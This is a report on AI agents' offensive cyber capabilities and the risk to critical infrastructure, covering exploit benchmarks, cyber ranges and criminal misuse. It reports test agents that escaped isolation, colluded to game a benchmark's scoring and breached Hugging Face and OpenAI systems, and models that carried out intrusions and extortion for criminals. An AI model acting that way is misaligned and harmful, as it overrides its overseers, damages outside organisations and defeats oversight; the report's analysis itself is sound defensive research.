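Scepticism about AI-written reports is understandable. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer project curl, ended its rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving a stream of worthless AI-generated submissions. A report with a reproducible crash is much easier to trust, so invented findings are probably a small problem, at least for the memory errors Anthropic reported. It is less certain how many of the real flaws would be useful to an attacker.

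The examples that Anthropic could discuss vary a lot in this respect. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over. Finding it took a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Researchers had missed it despite years of *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other flaws.

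A more serious case was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a certain file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit after several hours of scanning, with no human help beyond the initial request. Some luck was involved, because the defences that normally stop this kind of attack did not apply to that code. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

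Mythos Preview did less well against Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it did so by combining two, three or four flaws. That would be useful to an intruder who had already stolen an employee's password. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but failed to write a working exploit for it.

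The browser results were stronger, but people contributed more to the most severe ones. The model found flaws in several browsers and combined them into partial exploits without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more severe. In one case, they produced a web page that, when opened, immediately gave the attacker access to the core of the visitor's operating system.

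Anthropic also reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Professional testers estimated that some of the model's exploits would have taken them weeks. Both observations support the Uplift premise, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, because engineers at an AI company are more capable than most novices and Anthropic does not say how many requests failed.

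### How often exploits succeed

Benchmarks give a better idea of failure rates. CyberGym, which AI companies have used widely, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects and mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw. Reproducing flaws is now too easy a task to distinguish the best models' exploit-writing skills, and Anthropic did not include CyberGym among the five cyber tests it reported for Opus 5.

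Two newer benchmarks require a working exploit. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and a program checks how far its exploit gets. *ExploitGym* describes a larger benchmark of the same name, with 898 known flaws, of which 520 come from 161 open-source projects, 185 from V8, and the rest from the core of Linux. The agent must retrieve a secret that it can read only after breaking in, and another model judges whether it used the intended flaw.

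*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both benchmarks. The table also includes two of Anthropic's internal tests and shows the number of cases in which a model gained control of the program under attack.

| Test | What the model had to work on | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, with several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
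| OSS-Fuzz | About 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, with no flaw supplied | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws, two hours for each | 15 | 157 |

Some of these targets had less protection than real ones. The ExploitGym figures come from runs with security defences switched off, and the Firefox exploits ran in a stand-alone version of the JavaScript engine, outside the browser's sandbox. Even without those defences, Mythos Preview failed at more than 80 percent of the ExploitGym tasks, although two hours is a short time for such work. The ExploitBench result is more impressive, because the model succeeded against about half the flaws with V8's own sandbox on. But success there gives control of only a single browser tab, and a real attacker would have to go further.

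Training data might also have contained solutions, since the flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym were already public. But there are several reasons to think memory doesn't explain the results. Zero-days can't have been in the training data. Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 12 flaws that became public after its training data ended. These flaws were in *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Given eight tries at each, the model exploited all 12, for a simulated theft of $35 million. And in one ExploitBench task, it used a plan that Lee had once discussed privately with another exploit writer and dismissed as too complicated.

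A different objection is that Mythos Preview was not much better than GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from about the same time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of the disagreement to some testers having used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic announced in April. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

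Models have since become better at writing exploits. The security company FireCompass quotes ExploitBench scores from Anthropic of 78 percent for Mythos 5, 40 percent for Opus 4.8 and 34 percent for GPT-5.5. These scores may include credit for partial progress, so they can't be compared directly with the 21 exploits out of 41. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. If AI stopped improving at its December 2026 level, there would therefore still be models better at this than the one that caused alarm in April.

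Other companies' AI systems have similar abilities, as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra indicates. Google's agent Big Sleep found its first publicly announced zero-day in 2024, in SQLite, a small database program built into a very large number of phones, other devices and browsers. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Human analysts had seen signs of the planned attack, and the agent helped them find the flaw in time to stop it.

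### Weaknesses in old encryption

Some of the same strengths apply to codebreaking. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that codebreaking suits AI agents unusually well because the goals are exact and a computer can check an answer immediately, though models without specialised tools still get stuck on harder problems. Successful codebreaking could seriously threaten infrastructure. Equipment often checks a *digital signature* before installing software, so an attacker who could forge the maker's signature could pass off malware as a genuine update.

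In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had found two weaknesses in *RSA-1024*, an outdated version of a common method for encryption and digital signatures. RSA relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one, which in RSA-1024 has just over 300 digits. Experts guided the agents. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reported that two DeepMind researchers led the work, with the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

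Many systems add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it, partly to prevent forged signatures. DeepMind's first result is that padding no longer makes this kind of forgery harder if the attacker controls about half or more of the block that the device signs. In the experiment, two AI agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and repeated another team's forgery of a signature (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). Their calculation took the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, compared with 1,380 for the other team, mainly because of better code and organisation. At three cents per core-hour, a plausible price for rented computers, it would cost about $100,000.

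However, the attack works only if the signing device first answers about four billion requests containing data that the attacker chose, which would take 46 days at a thousand messages a second. The device must also sign the data exactly as it receives it. Many devices first compute a short digest of the message and sign that instead, which rules out this form of the attack. DeepMind tested the attack only on a software simulation of a signing device.

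The second result is a way to break many keys of the same length with less computation. After one preparatory calculation, which takes about as much computation as breaking a single key, the computation needed for each further key would fall by a factor of about 30. This estimate is theoretical, since nobody has yet implemented the method. The DeepMind team estimates that breaking a single key directly still takes between 500,000 and a million core-years.

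Modern systems almost always use RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more, which remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Older keys are likely to survive in infrastructure, among other places, because equipment stays in use for so long. For example, OPC UA, a common standard for communication between industrial devices, formerly allowed 1024-bit keys in security settings that are now obsolete. There seems to be no public count of the equipment that still depends on such keys. The largest RSA number anyone had factored by September 2026 had 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher did it with Claude's help on idle graphics processors, and explains why RSA-2048 is still out of reach for ordinary computers.

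Anthropic has had similar results with newer methods. In July 2026 it published attacks that Mythos Preview had developed on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. Neither attack breaks a system in current use. According to Anthropic, the attack on HAWK halves its effective key size. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reported that each attack cost about $100,000 in computing and that people mostly managed the project and verified the results. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer judged that the two results differ greatly in quality.

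On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical result that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant standards. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Ordinary software flaws are much more promising for an attacker who wants to cause a blackout next year.

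### How much of this applies to infrastructure

Power companies and hospitals use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so the results for Mythos Preview apply fairly directly to their office networks. The model's most useful ability against those networks may be exploiting known flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. The two examples that Anthropic published require a setting that well-protected machines usually disable. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An organisation that takes a month to install a patch used to be safe for part of that month because exploits took time to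 write, but it can no longer count on this if its attackers have such a model.

The evidence is thinner for the controllers that run physical equipment. Their makers rarely publish the source code, but this is no longer much of an obstacle, because Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program. It has found flaws this way in closed-source operating systems and in the built-in software of smartphones. Testing is a bigger difficulty. An agent can crash a copy of Firefox thousands of times an hour, but to test a controller it needs the device itself or a good simulation, and AddressSanitizer normally works only on software that can be rebuilt from source. But many older controllers lack the defences that stopped Mythos Preview on Linux, so they might be easier to exploit than a modern server if a model had a realistic copy to test.

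Attackers often don't need an exploit. Stuxnet used several zero-days, but attackers needed only stolen or factory-set passwords at Colonial Pipeline and in Poland. Better exploit writing would add little to attacks on such weak targets. It would help more against a large power company that has closed the easy ways in, or against a software supplier with thousands of customers, like the one Sandworm used to spread NotPetya.

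## Can present AI agents carry an attack through a whole network to industrial equipment?

An agent that can break into one computer may still fail to take over the network behind it, let alone make industrial equipment do something harmful. The best agents of late 2026 can take over a simulated office network, at least when no one is watching for intruders. They have also operated industrial equipment in laboratories. There is much less evidence that they could do lasting damage to a working plant.

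### Why a long attack is harder than a single flaw

Errors compound over a long attack. If any failure ends a 30-step attack, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has about a 21 percent chance of finishing (0.95^30).

Most failures don't end an attack, though. A wrong password may delay the agent by only a few seconds. If the agent can try each step twice, and the two tries are independent, each step succeeds 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 percent of the time, and the whole attack succeeds about 93 percent of the time.

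Defenders make retries risky, because a failed attempt can set off an alarm. Suppose the agent can retry as often as it likes, but each failure has a probability *d* of getting it caught and removed from the network. A step that works with probability *p* on each try then eventually succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* still at 95 percent, the 30-step attack works 73 percent of the time if defenders catch one failure in five, and 46 percent of the time if they catch half. Good monitoring may therefore protect a network even from an agent that rarely makes mistakes. The formula overstates the attacker's chances, since defenders may also notice steps that succeed. It also assumes that every try has the same chance of working, but an agent that misunderstands a system may keep failing in the same way.

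The agent must also keep track of what it has learned. A password found in the first hour may open a server that the agent discovers in the tenth, and by then it has read far more text than a model can take in at once. The scaffold therefore has to save notes and retrieve them when they become relevant.

### Results on simulated corporate networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, from exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack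 capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished in six of ten. The agents could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and AISI thinks they would probably have done better with more.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. It had no active defenders, its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find, and the agent began with access to the network. *Zero Energy*, AISI's hardest range to date, has no planted route and much stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

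Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate zones for office work, network management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and special workstations for administrators. The agents started on a connected machine, without passwords for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research zone. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

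GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for a run, compared with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, attacking a hundred such networks would cost less than $17,000. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would have to get around to buy the same service from OpenAI.

Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to alarms. The result therefore provides little evidence about the *d* in the calculation above. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's configuration let the agents reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer machines, so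 they skipped a stage that AISI had meant to include.

That mistake makes the test less clean but not necessarily less realistic, because a configuration error on a private mobile network also let the attacker in Poland get from a wind farm to a heat plant. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces another set of simulated networks, criticises many earlier tests for using small networks and fixed attack paths. Zero Energy has no fixed attack path, but it is still small. It also lacks the cloud services, real employees and forgotten old equipment that large companies usually have. Old equipment would probably help an attacker. Cloud services could help or hinder one, depending on how well the company had set them up.

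*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found a similar improvement on different tests. On its test of complete attacks, which require planning and recovery from failures, the average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" problems in a separate test of finding zero-days in real software and hardware. An agent working alone may still be unable to break into a target if the only way in requires solving a problem that hard, even if it can handle the rest of the network.

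### How long a task agents can manage

Another measure of progress is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given reliability. AISI measures this on self-contained hacking problems at 80 percent reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months.

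Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six problems that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per problem. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Both models date from spring, so any horizon for the models of December 2026 would be an extrapolation.

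There were only six long problems, and AISI had timed human experts on just a few of them. The problems also test separate skills, such as working out how a program behaves without its source code. The ranges are better evidence for the Reach premise because an agent could excel at eight-hour problems of this kind and still fail partway through an attack that combines twenty of them.

### What agents have done on real networks

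*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2025) reports a test in which ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, which ran existing models as a team, came second overall. It found nine genuine flaws, and 82 percent of its reports were valid. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did and had trouble with programs that needed a mouse and screen.

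Most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals on the same network, so the scaffold mattered a lot. This is important because scaffolds could still improve during a plateau. But the study scored participants on the individual flaws they found and did not require anyone to take over the whole network.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got much further into a real company, though no one had asked them to. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About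 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where many developers publish and download AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access in several parts of its infrastructure by the next day. They used previously unknown flaws and passwords that users had accidentally exposed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets and a database, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026).

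Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets its users download. Dubach cautions that this does not prove the agents lacked the access to do so. Such access would matter because an attacker who could alter software that thousands of organisations download would be in much the same position as Sandworm when it controlled the updates to M.E.Doc. The agents had no apparent reason to destroy anything, so the incident doesn't show how much damage they could have done if they had tried.

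The Hugging Face intrusion does show that a group of agents can carry an intrusion through a real, defended production network without human direction. The company itself detected the intrusion within days, largely with the help of AI, and made it public on 16 July.

OpenAI was slower to understand what was happening on its own network. Responders traced an alarm on 27 June to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests. Axios reported that the agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets. A new alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity, and OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face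 break-in a day later. OpenAI has more security expertise than almost any water utility, and the agents were conspicuous, so we shouldn't assume that a typical infrastructure company would notice a more careful intruder in time.

The incident is less representative of what an ordinary attacker could do, because most criminals could not pay for an effort on this scale. METR says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI says that the agents responsible used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

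The main model behind the incident was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Hugging Face may have been an easier target than Zero Energy. But the agents also shared discoveries and divided up the work, so when one agent completed a step, hundreds of others didn't have to repeat it. In effect, they had a very large number of retries. Testing one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what an attacker with a large budget can do with the same model, and the incident is weak evidence of what a lone agent can do. OpenAI says that Astra, a more capable model, was not involved.

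Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also got into real outside systems during tests that summer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own evaluations in July. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the four companies' models used basic means in most cases, such as exposed passwords. These cases are stronger evidence that many real systems are badly protected than that the models are ingenious, though both weak protection and ingenious models help attackers.

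Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a leading model can independently carry out every stage of an attack on a real network. Booz Allen, a consultancy that advises the US government on cybersecurity, uses the finding to argue for more spending on AI for both attack and defence. The Hugging Face break-in makes the claim plausible. However, the last of the report's seven stages is usually control of the organisation's Windows network. That may be nearly enough for an attack on a claims processor like Change Healthcare, but an attacker who wants to stop a turbine still has to get into the operational technology (OT).

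### From the office network to the equipment

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did not complete it. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. This range had no active defenders either.

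| Range | Model | Complete solutions | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate, 32 steps) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy (corporate, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automatic protection, no one responding |
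| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run | Automatic protection, no one responding |
| Cooling Tower (industrial, 7 steps) | GPT-5.5 | None | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |

If every step of a range were equally hard, Mythos Preview's six successes in ten on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, would imply that it got about 98 percent of the steps right. Its three in ten on Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, would imply only 84 percent. This suggests that an attack with fewer steps is not necessarily easier, but it does not prove that industrial systems are harder for the model, because the steps of the two ranges are probably not the same size. The Astra models might well do better, given their results on Zero Energy, but that range did not test them on industrial equipment.

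Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that in a Booz Allen laboratory test, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

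Industrial systems have traditionally been hard to attack because their equipment and protocols are unusual, documentation is scarce, engineering differs from site to site, and safety systems are independent. There is good evidence that AI helps attackers overcome some of these obstacles, but almost none that it helps with others.

Industrial networks often use equipment and protocols that an expert on office networks has never encountered. This unfamiliarity once kept out many capable hackers, and it is the obstacle that AI has most clearly reduced. Booz Allen's agents coped with systems they had not seen before. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries. A criminal who knows nothing about such controllers could probably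 get much of the necessary general knowledge from a model that complied with the requests.

**Scarce documentation.** Manuals for popular controllers are often easy to get, but the most important documents, such as wiring diagrams, alarm limits and the controllers' own programs, belong to the individual plant. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test of what models can do once they have information about a target. The industrial security company Frenos gave ten models details of possible targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular objectives. In 2,520 attempts to produce complete plans, three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18 to 32 percent of the time. Frenos did not name any of the models.

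The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36 percent of attempts, and the best American one in 5 percent. At a 36 percent success rate, three independent tries would produce at least one working plan about 74 percent of the time, which would be good enough for an attacker who could test every plan. But an attacker without a copy of the plant has no easy way to tell which plan works.

Because Frenos supplied the information, its test does not show whether an agent could obtain it. An intruder might find the documents on engineers' computers, and an agent can search thousands of stolen files much faster than a person. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that AI could quietly map an industrial network without the time limits that people face. This seems likely, because mapping is mostly searching and reading, which models already do well. But it is a prediction from a company that sells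 protection against such attacks.

**Engineering differs from site to site.** Even complete documents may not show how a plant will respond to a harmful command. Stuxnet's developers reportedly rehearsed on real centrifuges, and an agent would likewise need the equipment or an accurate simulation. Models could perhaps help build the simulation. None of these results show an agent learning enough about a real, working plant to break equipment that would take months to replace. Moving equipment in a laboratory is much easier, because the agent doesn't have to find a combination of conditions that the plant's designers failed to guard against.

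Retries are also least useful at this stage, because a wrong command at a power station may trigger a shutdown and alert engineers. If an attack ends with five plant-specific steps that each work 80 percent of the time, and the first mistake exposes the attack, those steps alone reduce the chance of success to 33 percent.

**Independent safety systems.** No public test seems to have required an AI agent to defeat a plant's safety controllers. The attackers behind Triton had digital access to such controllers and still triggered two safe shutdowns by mistake. It is speculation, but a model that is good at reading a controller's software might help a similar team avoid that mistake, especially if the team could buy the same device and practise on it.

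These last two obstacles matter most for attacks meant to cause explosions or destroy large machines. Locking operators out, erasing a controller's program or stopping a pump requires far less knowledge of the plant, as the attackers in Poland and Georgia demonstrated with little help from AI. Present agents could more plausibly do this at a poorly defended site, since it combines abilities they have already shown in laboratories and on real office networks. Industrial systems can also be sensitive to unexpected traffic, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack might therefore disrupt a service.

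In *Cyber chief*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped AISI review the design of Zero Energy, warned in November of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Crude attacks would be enough to fulfil that forecast, but operators could still use manual control and backups, which worked in Ukraine and Poland.

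## What have criminals and states done with AI so far?

Attacks of the kind the NCSC forecast have already reached infrastructure companies in Switzerland. In November 2026, the Swiss cybersecurity agency confirmed five cases of attackers using AI agents against organisations in the country. Four attacks succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure operators, but none caused major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

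Criminals and states now use AI at every stage of hacking, mostly to steal data, spy and extort money. No confirmed AI-assisted attack has physically damaged equipment or reached the threshold for a severe event. The Polish attacks of December 2025 came closest to being an exception, but the only sign of AI in them was in part of one data-wiping program.

### Help with individual tasks

Many attackers use AI models much as ordinary programmers do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to write malware, but only 6.5 percent had used it to move through a victim's network, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33 to 56 percent over the period. These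 figures may not hold for misuse in general, because Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*.

OpenAI's threat reports describe less ambitious misuse. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), attackers mostly added AI to their existing methods. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about scams and covert influence campaigns, not break-ins.

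By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google had also found the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it widely, but Google may have stopped them in time, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the exploit used a logic flaw in a popular administration tool to get past the second login check. A competent researcher could have found such a flaw by reading the code. AI may have given these criminals an ability they lacked or just saved them time.

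The most worrying case of this kind involves industrial equipment. In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were targeting a common family of industrial controllers. The attackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet and used AI to write scripts that could read and change the controllers' programs. The agencies thought AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

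So far the activity has mainly been reconnaissance and testing, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. The scripts also relied on free software libraries for communicating with such controllers, so a good programmer could have written them without AI, but a typical criminal could not have. TechRadar also describes the July attacks on Minnesota's water systems, but does not attribute any part of them to AI.

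### Malware that consults a model

Malware normally contains its own instructions, but a few programs get commands from a language model after they infect a computer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described one called LAMEHUG, which hackers had emailed to government officials. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. LAMEHUG sent plain descriptions of tasks to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face hosted. The model returned commands, and LAMEHUG ran them to gather information about the computer and copy documents.

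APT28 could easily have written those commands itself. Using AI may have made the malware somewhat harder to detect, since security software can't search a file for commands that aren't in it. But the malware had to contact an outside service, and a defender can block that connection or the service's owner can cut it off. Google later described another program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection, but it was still experimental and could not break into anything.

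Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a newer example, RAGE, an attack program that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency and uses a DeepSeek model to advise its operator on managing them. Agents that run on the attacker's own computers are probably more important than this kind of malware, though the malware has attracted a lot of attention. Such agents can adapt just as well to what they find, without making the victim's machine contact an AI service.

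### People in charge, AI at the keyboard

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed a data-extortion campaign in which a single criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions and had it scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. Claude then collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and copied their data. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

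Claude also chose which data to steal, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes designed to frighten them, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

Extortion gangs did all of this before AI, usually by dividing the work among several people. The campaign is good evidence that a model can replace some of those people. It is weaker evidence that a model can make up for a lack of skill, because Anthropic could see what the criminal asked Claude to do, but not what the criminal could have done without it.

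In a much larger theft, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* instead attributes the campaign to a small group. Both accounts draw on research by the security company Gambit, which counted 195 million identity and tax records among the stolen data. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent but eventually ran thousands of commands on government networks.

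One of the victims was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack from more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the industrial systems, and correctly identified it as a possible way into those systems. The attacker had not been looking for industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

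This is the clearest public case of a model helping a criminal try to reach physical equipment. A data thief working without AI might have overlooked the server. The attempt failed only because the utility had a better password than many other companies. The same approach might have succeeded in Poland, where much of the control equipment still had its factory password.

The 17,000-line program Claude wrote for the attack had 49 modules, all built on published techniques. Dragos concluded that AI had cut toolmaking from days or weeks to hours but had added no new ability to attack industrial systems.

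Help Net Security reports that in late June 2026, a suspected member of the ransomware operation The Gentlemen used Claude Code against six organisations, including an Australian energy utility. At one victim, the attacker asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them. At the utility, Claude tried to change the firewall's settings and failed. It then downloaded the configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, after which the firewall became unreachable. Mistakes like this can expose an intruder, but at an infrastructure company they could also cause an unintended outage.

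Some gangs mix human and automated work within one attack. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack in which some parts showed signs of a person at the keyboard and others showed signs of an AI agent working in a loop. It was the first such case that Baciu's company, Bitdefender, had investigated.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, the state-backed group that spied on US government departments in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrating on Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. AI agents did much of the work, but a person made each targeting decision. When a security product detected the operator's malware, agents rewrote and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

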